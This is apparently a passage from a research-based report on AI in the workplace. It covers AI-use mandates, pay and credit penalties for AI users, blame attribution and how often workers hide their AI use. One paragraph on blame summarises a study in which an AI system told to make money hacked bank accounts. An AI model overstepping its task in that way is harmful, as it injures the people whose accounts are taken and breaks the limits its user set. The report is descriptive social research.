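The penalty most plausibly fades when the people judging a colleague both use AI themselves and accept its use by others. National adoption figures are a poor guide to this because attitudes can differ between teams in the same workplace. Martin might disclose his AI use to one team without consequence, but lose a good project if he told the team down the hall. None of the three research groups tracked the penalty in one workplace as AI use spread there, so nobody has yet observed it shrinking.

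### Employers that demand AI use

Ruth, who writes her reports without AI, faces the opposite risk at some companies. Managers at the cybersecurity company Mimecast now consider AI in performance reviews. Tim Seamans, its vice president of AI acceleration, said employees who do not adopt an "AI-native mindset" would trend toward an under-delivering rating (Stoller, 2026, *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them*). Seamans says the company does not reward people for how much they use AI or how much time it saves them. But AI agents send managers regular reports on each employee's use, and a manager may find repeated reports about Ruth hard to ignore.

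Other companies have compared employees by how many tokens (the small units of text that a model processes) they use. The Decoder reports that a Meta employee built a leaderboard that covered more than 85,000 colleagues and gave heavy users titles such as "Token Legend". Some people left AI agents running for hours to raise their token counts. The employee took the leaderboard down two days after news of it broke. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta had told staff the previous year that "AI-driven impact" would be a "core expectation" in 2026.

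Amazon employees automated unnecessary tasks so that managers would see more AI activity, according to Ars Technica's *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* (2026). Fortune (2026) separately describes staff running trivial tasks to climb a leaderboard. By October, Amazon was warning workers to stop, and WOAI's *Amazon Warns Their Workers to Stop "Tokenmaxxing"* (2026) links employers' change of attitude to huge usage bills.

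Gergely reports in *The Pulse* similar padding by developers at Salesforce and Microsoft. Engineers who feel pressure to use AI have a reason not to hold it against an author, so that pressure, as well as familiarity, may help explain why reviewers at Microsoft did not detectably penalize AI use.

News reports show that padding happens, but not how much. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) measured it at a large medical-device company in China by analyzing every query that employees sent to an internal AI assistant. In the first month, only 14.8 percent of employees tried the assistant. The company then required about 5,000 people to send at least 200 queries a month. It warned employees the first time they missed the target and fined repeat offenders about 2 percent of average monthly pay.

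The mandate brought new users to the assistant, with 31.2 percent of employees using it for the first time in the following month. But 31 percent of queries were exact repeats or unrelated to work, and activity surged before each monthly deadline. Of the employees who used the assistant, 12 percent sent exactly 200 queries and 95 percent sent no more than 220. A manager could have told from these totals who had met the quota, but could have learned almost nothing about who used AI well.

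After three months, headquarters cut the target to 100 in a memo that some branches treated as binding and others as a guideline. Nineteen branches switched immediately and 15 kept the old target until the end of the year, so Gong and colleagues could compare employees under both targets in the same month. The lower target reduced queries by 30 percent, and repeated or off-task queries made up about 90 percent of the decline. Monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7 percent. The timing was not random, and better-run branches may have switched sooner, but sales had followed similar trends in both groups before the change.

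Surveys give very different estimates of how many workers overstate their use of AI or their skill with it. One in six US workers pretends to use AI, according to a survey of 1,047 professionals by the hiring platform Howdy, reported in Macao News' *A sixth of US workers pretend to use AI*. *A dolgozók úgy tesznek, mintha használnák az AI-t, hogy lenyűgözzék a főnöküket*, from the Hungarian site PCWPlus, reports a survey of 1,000 full-time US employees, conducted with the analytics company Visier, in which 48 percent admitted exaggerating how much they used AI or how good they were at it. But Lichtenberg's *Workers are lying less about AI* (2026) describes a survey by the software vendor WalkMe in which employees had largely stopped faking expertise. The results may differ largely because pretending to use AI, exaggerating one's use and faking expertise are different behaviors. All three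 companies sell to employers and have an interest in how the problem looks.

### The standing of people who abstain

In a survey reported by Fortune (2026), 77 percent of executives said they would not consider employees who refuse to become proficient in AI for promotions or leadership roles. The same research found that AI "super-users" were about three times as likely as slow adopters to have received both a promotion and a raise in the past year. This does not show that AI use earned them the promotion, because ambitious people may be quicker to learn new tools and also more likely to advance without them.

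Some people may even have been laid off for low AI use, according to 26 Meta employees who sued the company in July 2026. *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers* (Ortutay and Olson, 2026) reports their claim that Meta used dashboards of AI token use, among other data, to decide whom to lay off. The employees had taken medical, parental or family leave, when they could not add to their token counts. Meta says that the claims lack merit and that people, not AI, made the decisions. Whoever is right, a low count can mean that someone was away or had work that AI does badly, and a dashboard does not distinguish these cases from refusal to use AI.

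Whether *colleagues* think less of people who don't use AI is less certain. In the Duke hiring experiment, managers who used AI frequently tended to prefer candidates who used it daily. Molly Sands, who leads the research group at Atlassian, says that in the technology industry, people who don't use AI at all are now the ones who have to explain themselves. But the Microsoft experiment gives this little support. The upper end of its confidence interval puts any advantage for AI users at no more than 0.061 standard deviations, so authors who stated that they had used no AI lost little or nothing on average, assuming that reviewers noticed the statement.

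Those reviewers judged finished code written by strangers and did not have to wait for it. A teammate may come to resent Ruth's way of working if each of her reports takes four days and Martin's arrive sooner and are just as good. An experiment of this kind would not detect that resentment.

The rewards for using AI may also be unequal. Lean In reports that men are nearly 30 percent more likely than women to be praised for using AI at work. Some of that gap may exist because men use AI more. At the Chinese technology company, 43 percent of male engineers and 31 percent of female engineers had tried the assistant after a year. If the gap also holds among men and women who use AI equally, women gain less than men where employers reward AI use, as well as losing more where colleagues look down on it.

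## Who gets the credit, the pay and the blame for AI-assisted work?

People who set a worker's pay usually offer less if the worker used AI. *The AI Penalty* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2026) found this in 13 experiments with 4,956 participants. The cut appeared across different tasks, types of employment and forms of payment, with both real and hypothetical money.

### How large the pay cut is

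In the simplest of the 11 experiments in *The AI Penalization Effect*, an earlier version by Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues (2025), 303 people imagined running a small business that had paid designers $40 to $60 for about an hour's work. They had found a new designer to create an advertisement, and half also read that they had agreed to the designer's request to use AI. Participants then set the designer's fee on a slider from $0 to $100. The job would take about an hour in both versions, so they were not simply paying for fewer hours.

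| What participants decided | No AI | AI | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee for a new designer | $47 | $33 | 30% |
| Fee for a designer they had worked with for four years | $53 | $40 | 25% |
| Optional bonus for a salaried designer | $31 | $16 | 48% |
| Bonus for a web designer, normally $100 | $106 | $79 | 25% |
| Real bonus for one gig worker | $3.27 | $2.28 | 30% |
| Real $1 bonus split among four gig workers | $0.65 | $0.35 | 46% |

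The last two rows come from experiments with real gig workers, who do short tasks for pay. The researchers chose four social media posts of similar length and quality, each by a different worker. They randomly labeled two of the four workers as AI users, whether or not they had used AI. In one experiment, 140 people acting as managers divided $1 among the four workers. In the other, 505 people each saw one post and chose a bonus of up to $5. The workers received the average amounts.

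The labels were random, so differences in writing quality cannot explain the gap. The managers also had to give away the whole dollar, so they could not have split it as they did to save money. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) reports an experiment in which some participants spent their own money to reduce the earnings of peers who had used a language model.

The experiment about the long-standing designer counts against the idea that people discount AI-assisted work less when they know the worker's record. Its 200 participants cut the fee by about 25 percent whether they imagined having worked with the designer for four years or not at all. But they had not actually seen the designer do good work without AI, and that knowledge should make an AI label matter less.

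One of the cuts is easier to defend, because an employer who supplies AI tools has a reasonable claim to part of the gain. In another scenario, a company's five employees had become slightly more productive, and 79 percent of participants would have raised their pay. Only 52 percent would have done so when the improvement came mainly from AI tools that the employer had provided.

A lower price for one piece of work does not mean that AI users earn less overall. Kim and colleagues cite an analysis of Indian job advertisements in which jobs requiring AI use offered higher wages. They also cite a study of the freelancing platform Upwork, where monthly earnings in fields affected by generative AI fell by an estimated 5.2 percent relative to other fields. Both results concern labor markets and don't show how a manager would divide a bonus between Ruth and Martin.

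### Why people pay less, and what limits the cut

Participants in the earlier experiments thought that AI users deserved less credit. In one experiment, this belief statistically accounted for about $6 of an $11 cut in a designer's fee. But participants rated how much credit the designer deserved only after choosing the fee, so some may have been justifying a decision they had already made.

The 2026 version identifies two more specific reasons, perceived effort and perceived agency. *Agency* here means how much of the central intellectual or creative contribution comes from the person. Kim and colleagues found that workers who kept creative control of the core task recovered most of the lost pay. If the same is true of market research, Martin would lose less pay by using AI to collect sources than by letting it choose the forecast's assumptions.

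In an experiment with 471 participants, people offered a designer less pay for using AI but not for getting help from another designer. The average offer was $48.60 for working alone, $35.30 for using AI and $53.60 for working with another designer's help. Participants may have offered more in the last case because they assumed the second designer also needed paying. The result still rules out a general objection to assistance, much as the Duke experiments did for ratings of competence.

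Contracts partly protect the pay of workers who use AI. When a company customarily paid a $100 bonus, the belief that AI users deserved less credit reduced the bonus by about $27. When the designer's contract specified the $100, the reduction was about $17. An employer who paid less than a real contract required could face a legal claim, so contracts probably protect workers better than this scenario suggests. But many bonuses are discretionary, and so are most decisions about who leads the next project.

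Managers who give someone less credit for using AI may be guessing at what the AI did. Christoph Riedl, one of the researchers behind the pay experiments, says that managers who are told that a worker used AI, but not how, seem to assume that the worker had little agency. The Next Web's *Bosses want you to use AI. Then they credit the AI* describes a worker called Aubrey who spent more than a year speeding up a medical manufacturing process. At her manager's request, she played up the role of the chatbot Claude when she presented the project to senior leaders. Her manager then told the room that she had built it in a minute with AI. She later received a lukewarm review, and her boss admitted that the moment had counted against her. This is one person's account, but it shows how a vague statement about AI can obscure a year of work.

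### Which contributions earn credit

Jessica He, Stephanie Houde and Justin Weisz (2025) studied how people think credit should be divided between a person and an AI system. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) reports that they found people assign credit according to the type and amount of each contribution and who took the initiative.

In Martin's report, the *type* of contribution could be formatting a table or choosing which competitors to include. The *amount* might be one paragraph or the whole draft. *Initiative* depends on whether Martin asked the model to test a lower price or the model suggested it. Counting the words each wrote would measure only the amount. Martin might have written a tenth of the text and still made every decision that affects the forecast.

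*Who Shaped What?* (2026), a study of people editing images with AI, reviews research in which people judged who owned a piece of work by its originality, the effort involved and who had control. The last two criteria closely resemble the effort and agency that explain the pay cuts.

A record of Martin's conversation with the model would help, but it would not settle the question. *When No One Owns the Judgment* describes a method that traces an AI system's influence through each turn of a conversation. It suggests that AI may have little influence on a project's overall direction but more on small decisions, and that users do not always recognize this influence. Martin might sincerely believe he chose all the assumptions even though the model picked the base year for prices. Even a complete record would not show whether the model's help should reduce his professional credit, because that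 depends on what his employer expects of an analyst.

IBM's AI Attribution Toolkit is meant to supply some of the missing detail. According to The Next Web, users log how much a chatbot generated and what a person checked, and the toolkit produces a statement from their answers. Martin could use such a statement to mention his day of checking, but his manager would still have to take his word for it.

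### Less praise, but no less blame

A person who uses AI may receive less credit for a good result and still take full blame for a bad one. Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues, in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (2023), argue that this follows from ordinary ideas about responsibility. People can deserve blame just for being reckless or negligent, but to deserve credit they must put in effort, show talent or make a sacrifice. If Martin publishes a model's draft without reading it, he has done nothing to earn praise if the draft is good, but he can be blamed for carelessness if it is wrong. They warn of "achievement gaps", in which AI helps produce useful work that nobody can claim as an achievement.

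Their argument applies less well to careful users. Martin spent a day checking and found two untraceable figures, which takes skill and effort, so by their own principles he deserves some credit for a good report. The checking also makes him less negligent if he missed a third such figure.

*Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore. Participants read about Robin, who published a blog post that was either helpful or full of harmful disinformation. Robin had written it without AI, with a standard language model, or with a model trained on Robin's earlier writing. Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how much credit or blame Robin deserved.

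Using a standard model instead of writing by hand lowered Robin's credit for a helpful post by 25 points in the United States, 19 in the United Kingdom and 12 in China. It increased blame for a harmful post by 11 points in the United Kingdom, but made no reliable difference in the United States or China. A programming error spoiled this comparison in Singapore.

With the personalized model, however, Robin did not get reliably less credit than for writing by hand, apparently because participants saw the output as coming from Robin's past work. This supports the idea that agency affects credit, since Robin put no more effort into the new post than with the standard model.

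In every version of the story, however, Robin only skimmed the post before publishing it. Because the experiment tested only how people judge a careless user, it cannot show whether they would blame Martin less for an error that remained after a day of checking. One American participant wrote, "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility," which suggests that some people would blame Martin just as much.

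An IT developer called Deepak began openly crediting the coding agents he used. His managers soon assumed that the agents had done all his good work, and he thinks this delayed a promotion. "The praise goes to AI, but going through its content is our responsibility," he told Business Insider, whose reporting The Next Web summarizes.

Such an asymmetry could discourage the people who use AI best. Suppose a good report earns an analyst $1,000 and a bad one costs $500. Suppose also that AI users get 30 percent less for a good report, in line with several of the pay experiments, but lose the full $500 for a bad one. The success rates from the earlier invented example then give these averages:

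- A strong analyst earns $700 per report without AI and $580 with it, even though AI raises the share of good reports from 80 to 90 percent.
- A weak analyst loses $200 per report without AI and earns $340 with it.

Strong analysts do better by avoiding AI or keeping quiet about using it, unless it lets them finish many more reports. Weak analysts still gain from using it openly. The company's pay rules would then make open AI use a sign of a weak analyst, and managers who already thought AI users were less able would seem to have been right.

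### When people blame the AI

People sometimes blame an AI system more than its user. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 participants read about someone who told an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. Participants thought the system was more to blame than the user and better able to foresee the harm.

The contrast with Robin makes sense because Robin chose to publish a post that a careful reading could have prevented, whereas the user in this story asked for something harmless and did not choose the method. Martin's position is closer to Robin's as long as he reads the report before handing it over. It would be closer to the other user's if he let an AI agent collect data, run the analysis and email the client by itself.

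Describing an AI system as an agent or as a tool also affects where people place responsibility, because it changes how humanlike they think the system is. Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) found this in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, a study conducted after an AI-generated portrait sold for $432,000 at Christie's.

Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* that Boston Consulting Group found a similar effect at work. More than 1,200 human resources and finance professionals assessed the same document, which contained several errors. Each believed it came from a human employee, an AI tool or a named AI "employee". Those who thought an AI employee had produced it felt less accountable, tended to blame the AI for a mistake and were more likely to ask a colleague to review the document. A manager who calls Martin's model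 a member of the team may therefore make Martin feel less responsible for catching its errors.

A company cannot cut an AI model's pay, so any blame that people place on AI must shift to someone else or disappear. To study where it goes, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 US participants to act as jurors. Each participant read two of four stories in which AI contributed to an accidental harm, such as the deletion of a company's data, and divided the fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company providing the AI (the deployer) and the AI system itself. The researchers then told participants that an AI system cannot bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

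About 36 percent of participants had given the AI system some of the fault in at least one story. For a leaked manuscript, three of them first assigned 10 percent of the fault to the victim, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI system. One then moved all 15 points to the deployer. Another scaled up the three human parties' shares in proportion, to 12 percent for the victim, 47 for the deployer and 41 for the user. The third raised the victim's share to 25 percent and the user's to 45, but lowered the deployer's to 30. If the victim had lost $100,000 and the law reduced compensation by the victim's share of the fault, the increase in that share from 10 to 25 percent would have cost the victim $15,000.

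How often blame shifts in this way depends on the standard of comparison. One standard is that the deployer should take over all of the AI system's fault. In 73 percent of the 97 cases in which participants had blamed the AI, some of that fault went to the user or victim instead. Another standard is that everyone else's share should grow in proportion, and users or victims received more than that in 27 percent of cases. The lower figure is better evidence that people actively shift blame, because the higher one includes people who kept the other shares in proportion. Even the lower figure may include some people who changed their minds on a second reading, since this part of the study was not a randomized comparison.

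Workplaces face a similar problem when someone says that "the AI got it wrong". The software vendor is rarely present, and the blame could fall on Martin, on the managers who chose the tool, or on the teammate who used the wrong figure in her forecast. Blaming the teammate would resemble what the jurors did when they raised the victim's share of the blame, and she might reasonably resent it if nobody had told her that the figure came from a model.

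### Why the record of who did what is often wrong

Martin may not remember which ideas were his. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026) asked 184 people to think of five solutions to each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the ocean, and to write a sentence about each solution. Participants used a chatbot for the ideas, the sentences, both or neither. About a week later, they looked at their 40 sentences mixed with 20 they had never seen, and said where each idea and sentence had come from.

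Participants were worst at identifying an idea's source when they had mixed their own work with the chatbot's. Compared with ideas they had thought of and written up alone, their odds of being right were 86 percent lower when the chatbot had written up their idea, and 95 percent lower when they had written up the chatbot's idea. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so someone who was right about 95 percent of their unaided ideas would still be right about roughly 73 percent of the first kind of mixed idea and 49 percent of the second.

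Participants also overestimated their accuracy, by 12 percent for ideas and 6 percent for sentences. Psychologists have found that when people cannot recall where they got something, they rely on cues such as how easily it comes to mind. After a user rewords a chatbot's fluent suggestion, it can easily feel like their own idea. Martin might also make the opposite error and credit the model with an insight of his own.

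Annual reviews usually take place much more than a week after the work was done. Martin could be honest in December about a report he wrote in March and still describe his part in it wrongly. The study used short, invented tasks, and people may more clearly remember the decisions in a report they worked on for days. Even so, notes made at the time would be safer than memory.

Joint work creates a further problem, because a team can disclose AI use without saying which member was responsible for it. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the research assistant*, studied 56,585 records in 24 series of economics working papers, which economists circulate before journal publication. In the series published by institutions such as universities and central banks, the share of papers disclosing AI use rose from zero in 2022 to about one in six in 2026.

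Such a disclosure usually covers all the authors without identifying who used AI. The whole team then shares any stigma, which protects the author who used AI but harms one who did not. If Ruth and Martin merged their reports and added a line about AI, a manager who gave less credit for AI-assisted work would probably give Ruth less credit too.

Readers also cannot work out the answer from how often teams disclose AI use. In Fourie's data, solo papers contained disclosures more often than co-authored papers, although the difference disappeared in comparisons of papers by the same economist. Neither result fits a model in which each author decides independently. If each author had a 10 percent chance of prompting a disclosure, 10 percent of solo papers and 27 percent of three-author papers would contain one. Teams seem to decide together whether to disclose.

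Writing style is a poor guide to whether a paper's authors used AI. Only about one in seven papers that disclosed AI use triggered a detector of AI-like prose. Among disclosures detailed enough to classify, about four in five mentioned tasks such as coding or data analysis. The person who used the AI may not be an author. Papers that disclosed AI use credited about 0.55 more named research assistants than other papers by the same economist, and an assistant who cleans data or writes code may well be the one using the tool.

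### Dividing a bonus between Ruth and Martin

Suppose the two analysts' reports are equally good, and their manager has a $1,000 bonus to divide between them. The split depends on what the bonus is meant to reward.

| Basis for the split | Ruth | Martin |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome: two equally good reports | $500 | $500 |
| Effort: four days of work against one | $800 | $200 |
| Judgment: ten key decisions against six | $625 | $375 |
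| Judgment: ten key decisions each | $500 | $500 |
| The average split in the $1 experiment | $650 | $350 |

Paying for the outcome is the simplest rule, and the manager does not need to know who used AI. It could favor Martin if the company wants more reports. If each report takes only one day of his own time, he could finish four while Ruth finishes one, and receive $800. But the rule works only if the manager can tell good reports from bad ones. An unchecked report that looked just as polished would also earn $500 until somebody found the error.

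Effort is the hardest basis to defend for a bonus on finished work, because Ruth would earn more for taking longer even if the client gained nothing. Rewarding effort makes more sense if the company asked her to work without AI, perhaps because the client had forbidden it, since she then spent the extra three days on the company's behalf.

To reward judgment, the manager has to find out who made the important decisions. In the table, each report is assumed to rest on ten of them, such as which sources to trust and how prices would change. Ruth made all of hers. If Martin made or properly checked only six and accepted the model's choices on the other four, he gets $375. If he can explain and defend all ten, he gets as much as Ruth, regardless of how much of the text the model wrote.

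The managers in the $1 experiment arrived at a split close to the one for six decisions, but they knew nothing about anyone's decisions and had only a label that the researchers had assigned at random. A manager who gives Martin $350 because he "used AI" may be right by luck, but would give him the same amount if Martin had checked everything.

Judgment is also the fairest basis for blame. If a wrong figure in Martin's report costs the client money, the manager can ask whether he accepted it without checking or traced it to a source that turned out to be false. Only the first is careless, and Ruth could make either mistake without AI. The manager should ask both analysts to note their main decisions when they hand in their reports, before anyone knows whether the forecast was right and while they still remember who decided what.

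## How many people hide their AI use, and why?

A manager who asks Martin to note his main decisions has to rely on him to say which ones he left to the model. If Martin does, he risks losing status, part of his bonus and perhaps the lead on the next project. Many workers in his position keep quiet. Survey estimates of the share who do so range from about one-fifth to three-fifths, in large part because the surveys define hiding differently.

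### The cost of being honest

*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports that trust fell in all 13 experiments, with more than 5,000 participants in total, when people disclosed their AI use. According to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), students trusted a professor 16 percent less when they learned that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18 percent less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20 percent less.

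Trust fell even when people softened the disclosure by saying that AI had only proofread the text or that a human had reviewed its output. It also fell when disclosure was mandatory, so Martin could not count on his teammates to excuse him just because a rule had made him tell them.

Disclosure lowered trust even among people who already knew about the AI use. This fits the suspicion that part of the penalty in Atlassian's experiment was a reaction to the announcement itself. A general dislike of AI does not explain the result. Glessmer (2025) notes in a commentary on the paper that people trusted AI working alone more than they trusted a person who used AI.

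Trust fell further when someone else revealed the AI use, for example after running the work through an AI detector. Schilke told Ober that this was "the worst possible outcome as far as trust is concerned."

The fall was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate. Reimann said that it appeared even among people who often used AI. But the Chinese engineers who had adopted their company's assistant gave AI users only slightly lower competence ratings, and people may think a colleague is competent without being willing to depend on them.

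A short disclosure may reduce trust less than a detailed one. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, showed people news articles with no disclosure, one line about AI, or a detailed account of its use. Only the detailed account lowered trust. If teammates react as news readers do, a full description of what the model did could lower trust in Martin more than a single line would, but his teammate needs the full description to know what to check.

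### Why disclosure lowers trust

In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann attribute the fall in trust to a loss of *legitimacy*, the sense that a person's behavior is proper in its setting. They propose that observers first notice that using AI is unusual for the job, which makes them question whether the person is committed to the work and whether the result is authentic, meaning it reflects the person's own judgment. Doubts on either point would then lower trust.

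The researchers first asked 130 people to imagine that an acquaintance, a human resources manager, had started using ChatGPT to screen job applicants. Seventy-six had concerns about whether this was appropriate. They wrote that it was not common practice, that she was "taking the easy route" or that it seemed insincere. However, the questions steered them toward these answers. One asked how her behavior might conflict with "doing their job properly," which invites a comment about effort.

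In the experiment that followed, 94 people imagined working in a warehouse and read a letter in which the managing director dismissed a coworker. Half learned that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT, and the rest saw no mention of AI. Trust in the director averaged 2.38 among those who learned about ChatGPT and 2.81 among the rest, a difference of about 15 percent. But a dismissal letter is more personal than a market report, so Martin might lose less trust.

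If the theory is right, the penalty could shrink as AI use becomes routine, because observers would no longer see it as unusual. That would fit the lack of a detectable penalty at Microsoft. But the experiment cannot confirm the order of the steps, because the researchers measured all three perceptions without varying any of them separately.

### When hiding pays

Let *D* be the harm to Martin from disclosing his AI use and *E* the harm if he hides it and is exposed. If the chance of exposure is *p*, hiding it does him *p* × *E* of harm on average, so he is better off hiding it as long as *p* is below *D*/*E*.

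Suppose, with invented numbers, that disclosing his AI use would cost Martin $300 in lost bonuses and being exposed would cost him $900. Hiding it costs him less on average if the chance of exposure is below one-third (300/900). For example, hiding costs an average of $180 if the chance is 20 percent, but $450 if it is 50 percent, which is more than the $300 he would lose by disclosing.

Even when exposure costs more than disclosure, hiding AI use can cost less on average if exposure is unlikely. If exposure cost $375 instead of $900, hiding would cost less than disclosing as long as the chance of exposure was below 80 percent. To predict whether people will hide their AI use, a manager would need to know how much worse exposure is than disclosure and how often hidden use is exposed in that team.

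The calculation can also change when people work together for a long time. Suppose each report carries a 5 percent chance of exposure. Hiding AI use in one report costs Martin $45 on average. Over ten reports, the chance that someone finds out at least once is about 40 percent, which raises the average cost to about $360. If a single disclosure would settle the matter for $300, he should disclose. If he would lose another $300 every time he disclosed, hiding would still be much cheaper.

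The rule leaves out harm to anyone but Martin. If he hides his AI use, his teammate does not know which figures came from a model, but *D* and *E* do not include that harm to her. The rule also leaves out his conscience, though he may think it wrong to let people believe he wrote every word. If his team celebrates AI, disclosure may do him no harm or even help him, and then he has no reason to hide his use.

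A company rule that requires disclosure raises *E*, because exposure then reveals a broken rule as well as AI use, and enforcing the rule raises *p*. Schilke and Reimann warn in their 2026 paper that without strong enforcement, such a rule mainly burdens the people who obey it. In a summary of their research for the University of Arizona, they suggest that the threat of exposure can make a mandatory policy work.

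### What the surveys count as hiding

A widely quoted figure is that 57 percent of employees who use AI hide their use. It comes from University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), which surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries, about 32,000 of them employees, between November 2024 and January 2025.

The figure combines answers to a question about how often people had avoided revealing their AI use at work and another about how often they had presented AI-generated content as their own. Startup Daily gives the separate results as 61 and 55 percent, including people who answered "rarely." Without them, the results fall to 42 and 39 percent.

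Most other surveys come from companies that sell software or services to employers or AI users. *Employees are using AI at work but hiding it from their bosses* (Braun, 2025) reports a survey by the software company Ivanti. TechRadar's *Intentionally hide using AI* covers research by PagerDuty, another software company, and Tech.co's *Gen Z Most Likely to Sneakily Use AI Without Telling the Boss* covers a survey by the payroll company Gusto. The Next Web's *Nearly half of adults would hide AI use in their work* describes a July 2026 poll of 7,200 adults by Use.AI, which gives customers access to several AI models. Atlassian surveyed 1,006 US knowledge workers in April and May 2026, separately from its experiment.

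| Source | What the survey counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University of Melbourne and KPMG | AI users who had ever avoided revealing their use at work | 61% |
| The Next Web | Adults who would not reveal AI's role in work under their own name | 46% |
| Tech.co | US workers who had used AI without first asking their manager | 45% |
| TechRadar | Office workers who had shared AI-assisted work without disclosure | 38% |
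| TechRadar | AI users who would deliberately avoid telling managers | About 33% |
| Braun | Workers who keep their AI use secret from their employer | Nearly 33% |
| Atlassian | Knowledge workers who are not "entirely transparent" with managers and peers | Just over 20% |

Atlassian instead reports the share of workers who are open about their AI use, and puts those who are entirely transparent at nearly 80 percent. Elsewhere in the same report, it describes roughly three in four as "vocal" about their use. It does not give the exact question, so it is hard to tell what counted as transparent.

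The highest and lowest figures in the table can both be true. Someone who once didn't mention using AI in an email to a client counts toward the 61 percent, but could reasonably tell Atlassian that they are open about their use. Suppose that 80 of 100 AI users call themselves transparent, and that the other 20 have all avoided revealing their use at some point. For the total to reach 61, 41 of the 80 must have done so too. Plausibly, about half of generally open people have kept quiet at least once.

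Some of the answers do not describe hiding, since a worker who uses AI without asking permission may mention it freely afterward. The Use.AI poll asked people what they would do, which may differ from what they have done. Shadow AI Watch reports a survey in which 53 percent of workers were not transparent about their AI use. Only 23 percent said their manager had no idea or that they were actively hiding it, while the other 30 percent chose when and whom to tell.

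The samples also differ, since Atlassian surveyed only knowledge workers in the United States, while the Melbourne survey covered many occupations and countries. The two surveys were also more than a year apart, and people may have become more open between them. Schilke and Reimann cite an older survey, by the workplace app Fishbowl, in which 70 percent of workers who used ChatGPT for their jobs in 2023 were not telling their boss. These surveys asked different people different questions, so although their figures could suggest a steady decline in hiding, they don't establish one.

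If Atlassian's figure is roughly right, most workers are open about using AI, even though its experiment found that people who disclose it get fewer recommendations. Some may work in teams where disclosure does them little harm, or with colleagues who already know them well. Others may think that people would find out anyway. It's also possible that workers are less open than they told Atlassian.

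### Do people admit to using AI?

Surveys of AI use in the same setting can differ by as much as 40 percentage points. In *Underreporting of AI use* (2026), Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas tested whether social desirability bias could explain this. They asked 338 university students about their own AI use and their peers'. Imas says in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* that they asked students about themselves, then repeated the same questions about a "representative friend." People may describe a friend's behavior more honestly than their own because the answer does not make them look bad.

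Students reported 30 points more AI use among their peers than for themselves. If they were typical of their peers and everyone answered accurately, the two results should have matched. As KQED points out, students may have underreported their own use, overestimated their peers' use, or both. Kale favors underreporting and says students do not want peers to think they are dishonest or unable to do the work. But a student who sees one friend use AI every day may also assume that most people do.

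Another method, the *list experiment*, avoids guesses about peers. Researchers give half the participants a list of harmless statements and the other half the same list plus a sensitive one. Participants report only how many statements apply to them, so nobody has to admit to any particular one. The difference between the groups' average counts gives the share of people to whom the sensitive statement applies. The newsletter The Cheat Sheet describes a study of undergraduates in which this method found almost three times as many students cheating with AI as direct questions did.

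These results come from students, who may face punishment for using AI in ways that many employers allow, so the gap at work is probably smaller. It cannot be threefold for the Melbourne figure, because three times 57 percent exceeds 100 percent. However, the Melbourne researchers warn that even their anonymous survey may understate how often employees use AI inappropriately.

Surveys may undercount people who hide their AI use, because some may deny hiding it and others may deny using AI at all. Suppose that 70 of 100 workers use AI and 20 of them, or 29 percent of users, hide it. If ten of those 20 say they do not use AI and the other ten admit hiding it, the survey will find that 10 of 60 users, or 17 percent, hide their use. Where employers demand AI use, the bias may be in the opposite direction, since workers have a reason to exaggerate how much they use AI and how open they are about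 it.

### Removing the traces of AI

Shame is not always the reason people hide their AI use. In the survey reported by Shadow AI Watch, 59 percent of workers who used AI felt no guilt about how they used it, and only 10 percent felt they were cheating.

Xia, Constantinides and colleagues (2026), in *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It*, interviewed 19 knowledge workers who used generative AI at least once a week. Many edited its output until it no longer looked AI-generated. The researchers call this *concealment* when people do it to avoid being judged and *critique* when they do it because the work isn't good enough, though the same person can do both.

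Some participants treated the editing as proof of expertise. A university lecturer had learned that words such as "delves" and "underscores" suggested that students were using AI, and he kept them out of his own writing. "If you're very clever, no one actually knows you've used it," he said. A bid writer recognized AI-generated answers in colleagues' drafts and teased them about it, partly to show that she could tell.

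This kind of editing can improve a document by replacing generic claims with details about the client, which may spare a teammate some workslop. But a smooth style doesn't show that the facts are right. If Martin removed every "delves" from his report but left in the two figures he could not trace, his teammate would have less reason to suspect that those figures were wrong.

Hiding AI use can also win a person credit. One participant, who worked in social media and human resources, used AI to fix a colleague's spreadsheet formula and didn't mention it. "She thought I was a genius," he said, and he liked being the person colleagues came to for help. In Ivanti's survey, the most common reason for secrecy was a similar one, keeping a "secret advantage" over peers (36 percent), followed by fear of losing one's job (30 percent).

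Others saw nothing to disclose. A software engineer said nobody cared how he got the job done, and a professor compared AI to Google and Excel, which she would not discuss with colleagues either. Their silence could mislead colleagues even though they were not trying to deceive anyone.

Hiding AI use also prevents teammates from learning from each other. Another engineer found out in a weekly meeting that colleagues used AI to write tests for their code, which had not occurred to him. When everyone on a team hides such methods, each person has to work out alone which methods exist and what errors they produce.

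The researchers interviewed only 19 people between December 2024 and January 2025, too few to show how common any of these motives is. They excluded people whose employers prohibited generative AI, so the participants had less to fear from disclosure than workers who would be breaking a rule.

### Hiding from colleagues, from managers and from a ban

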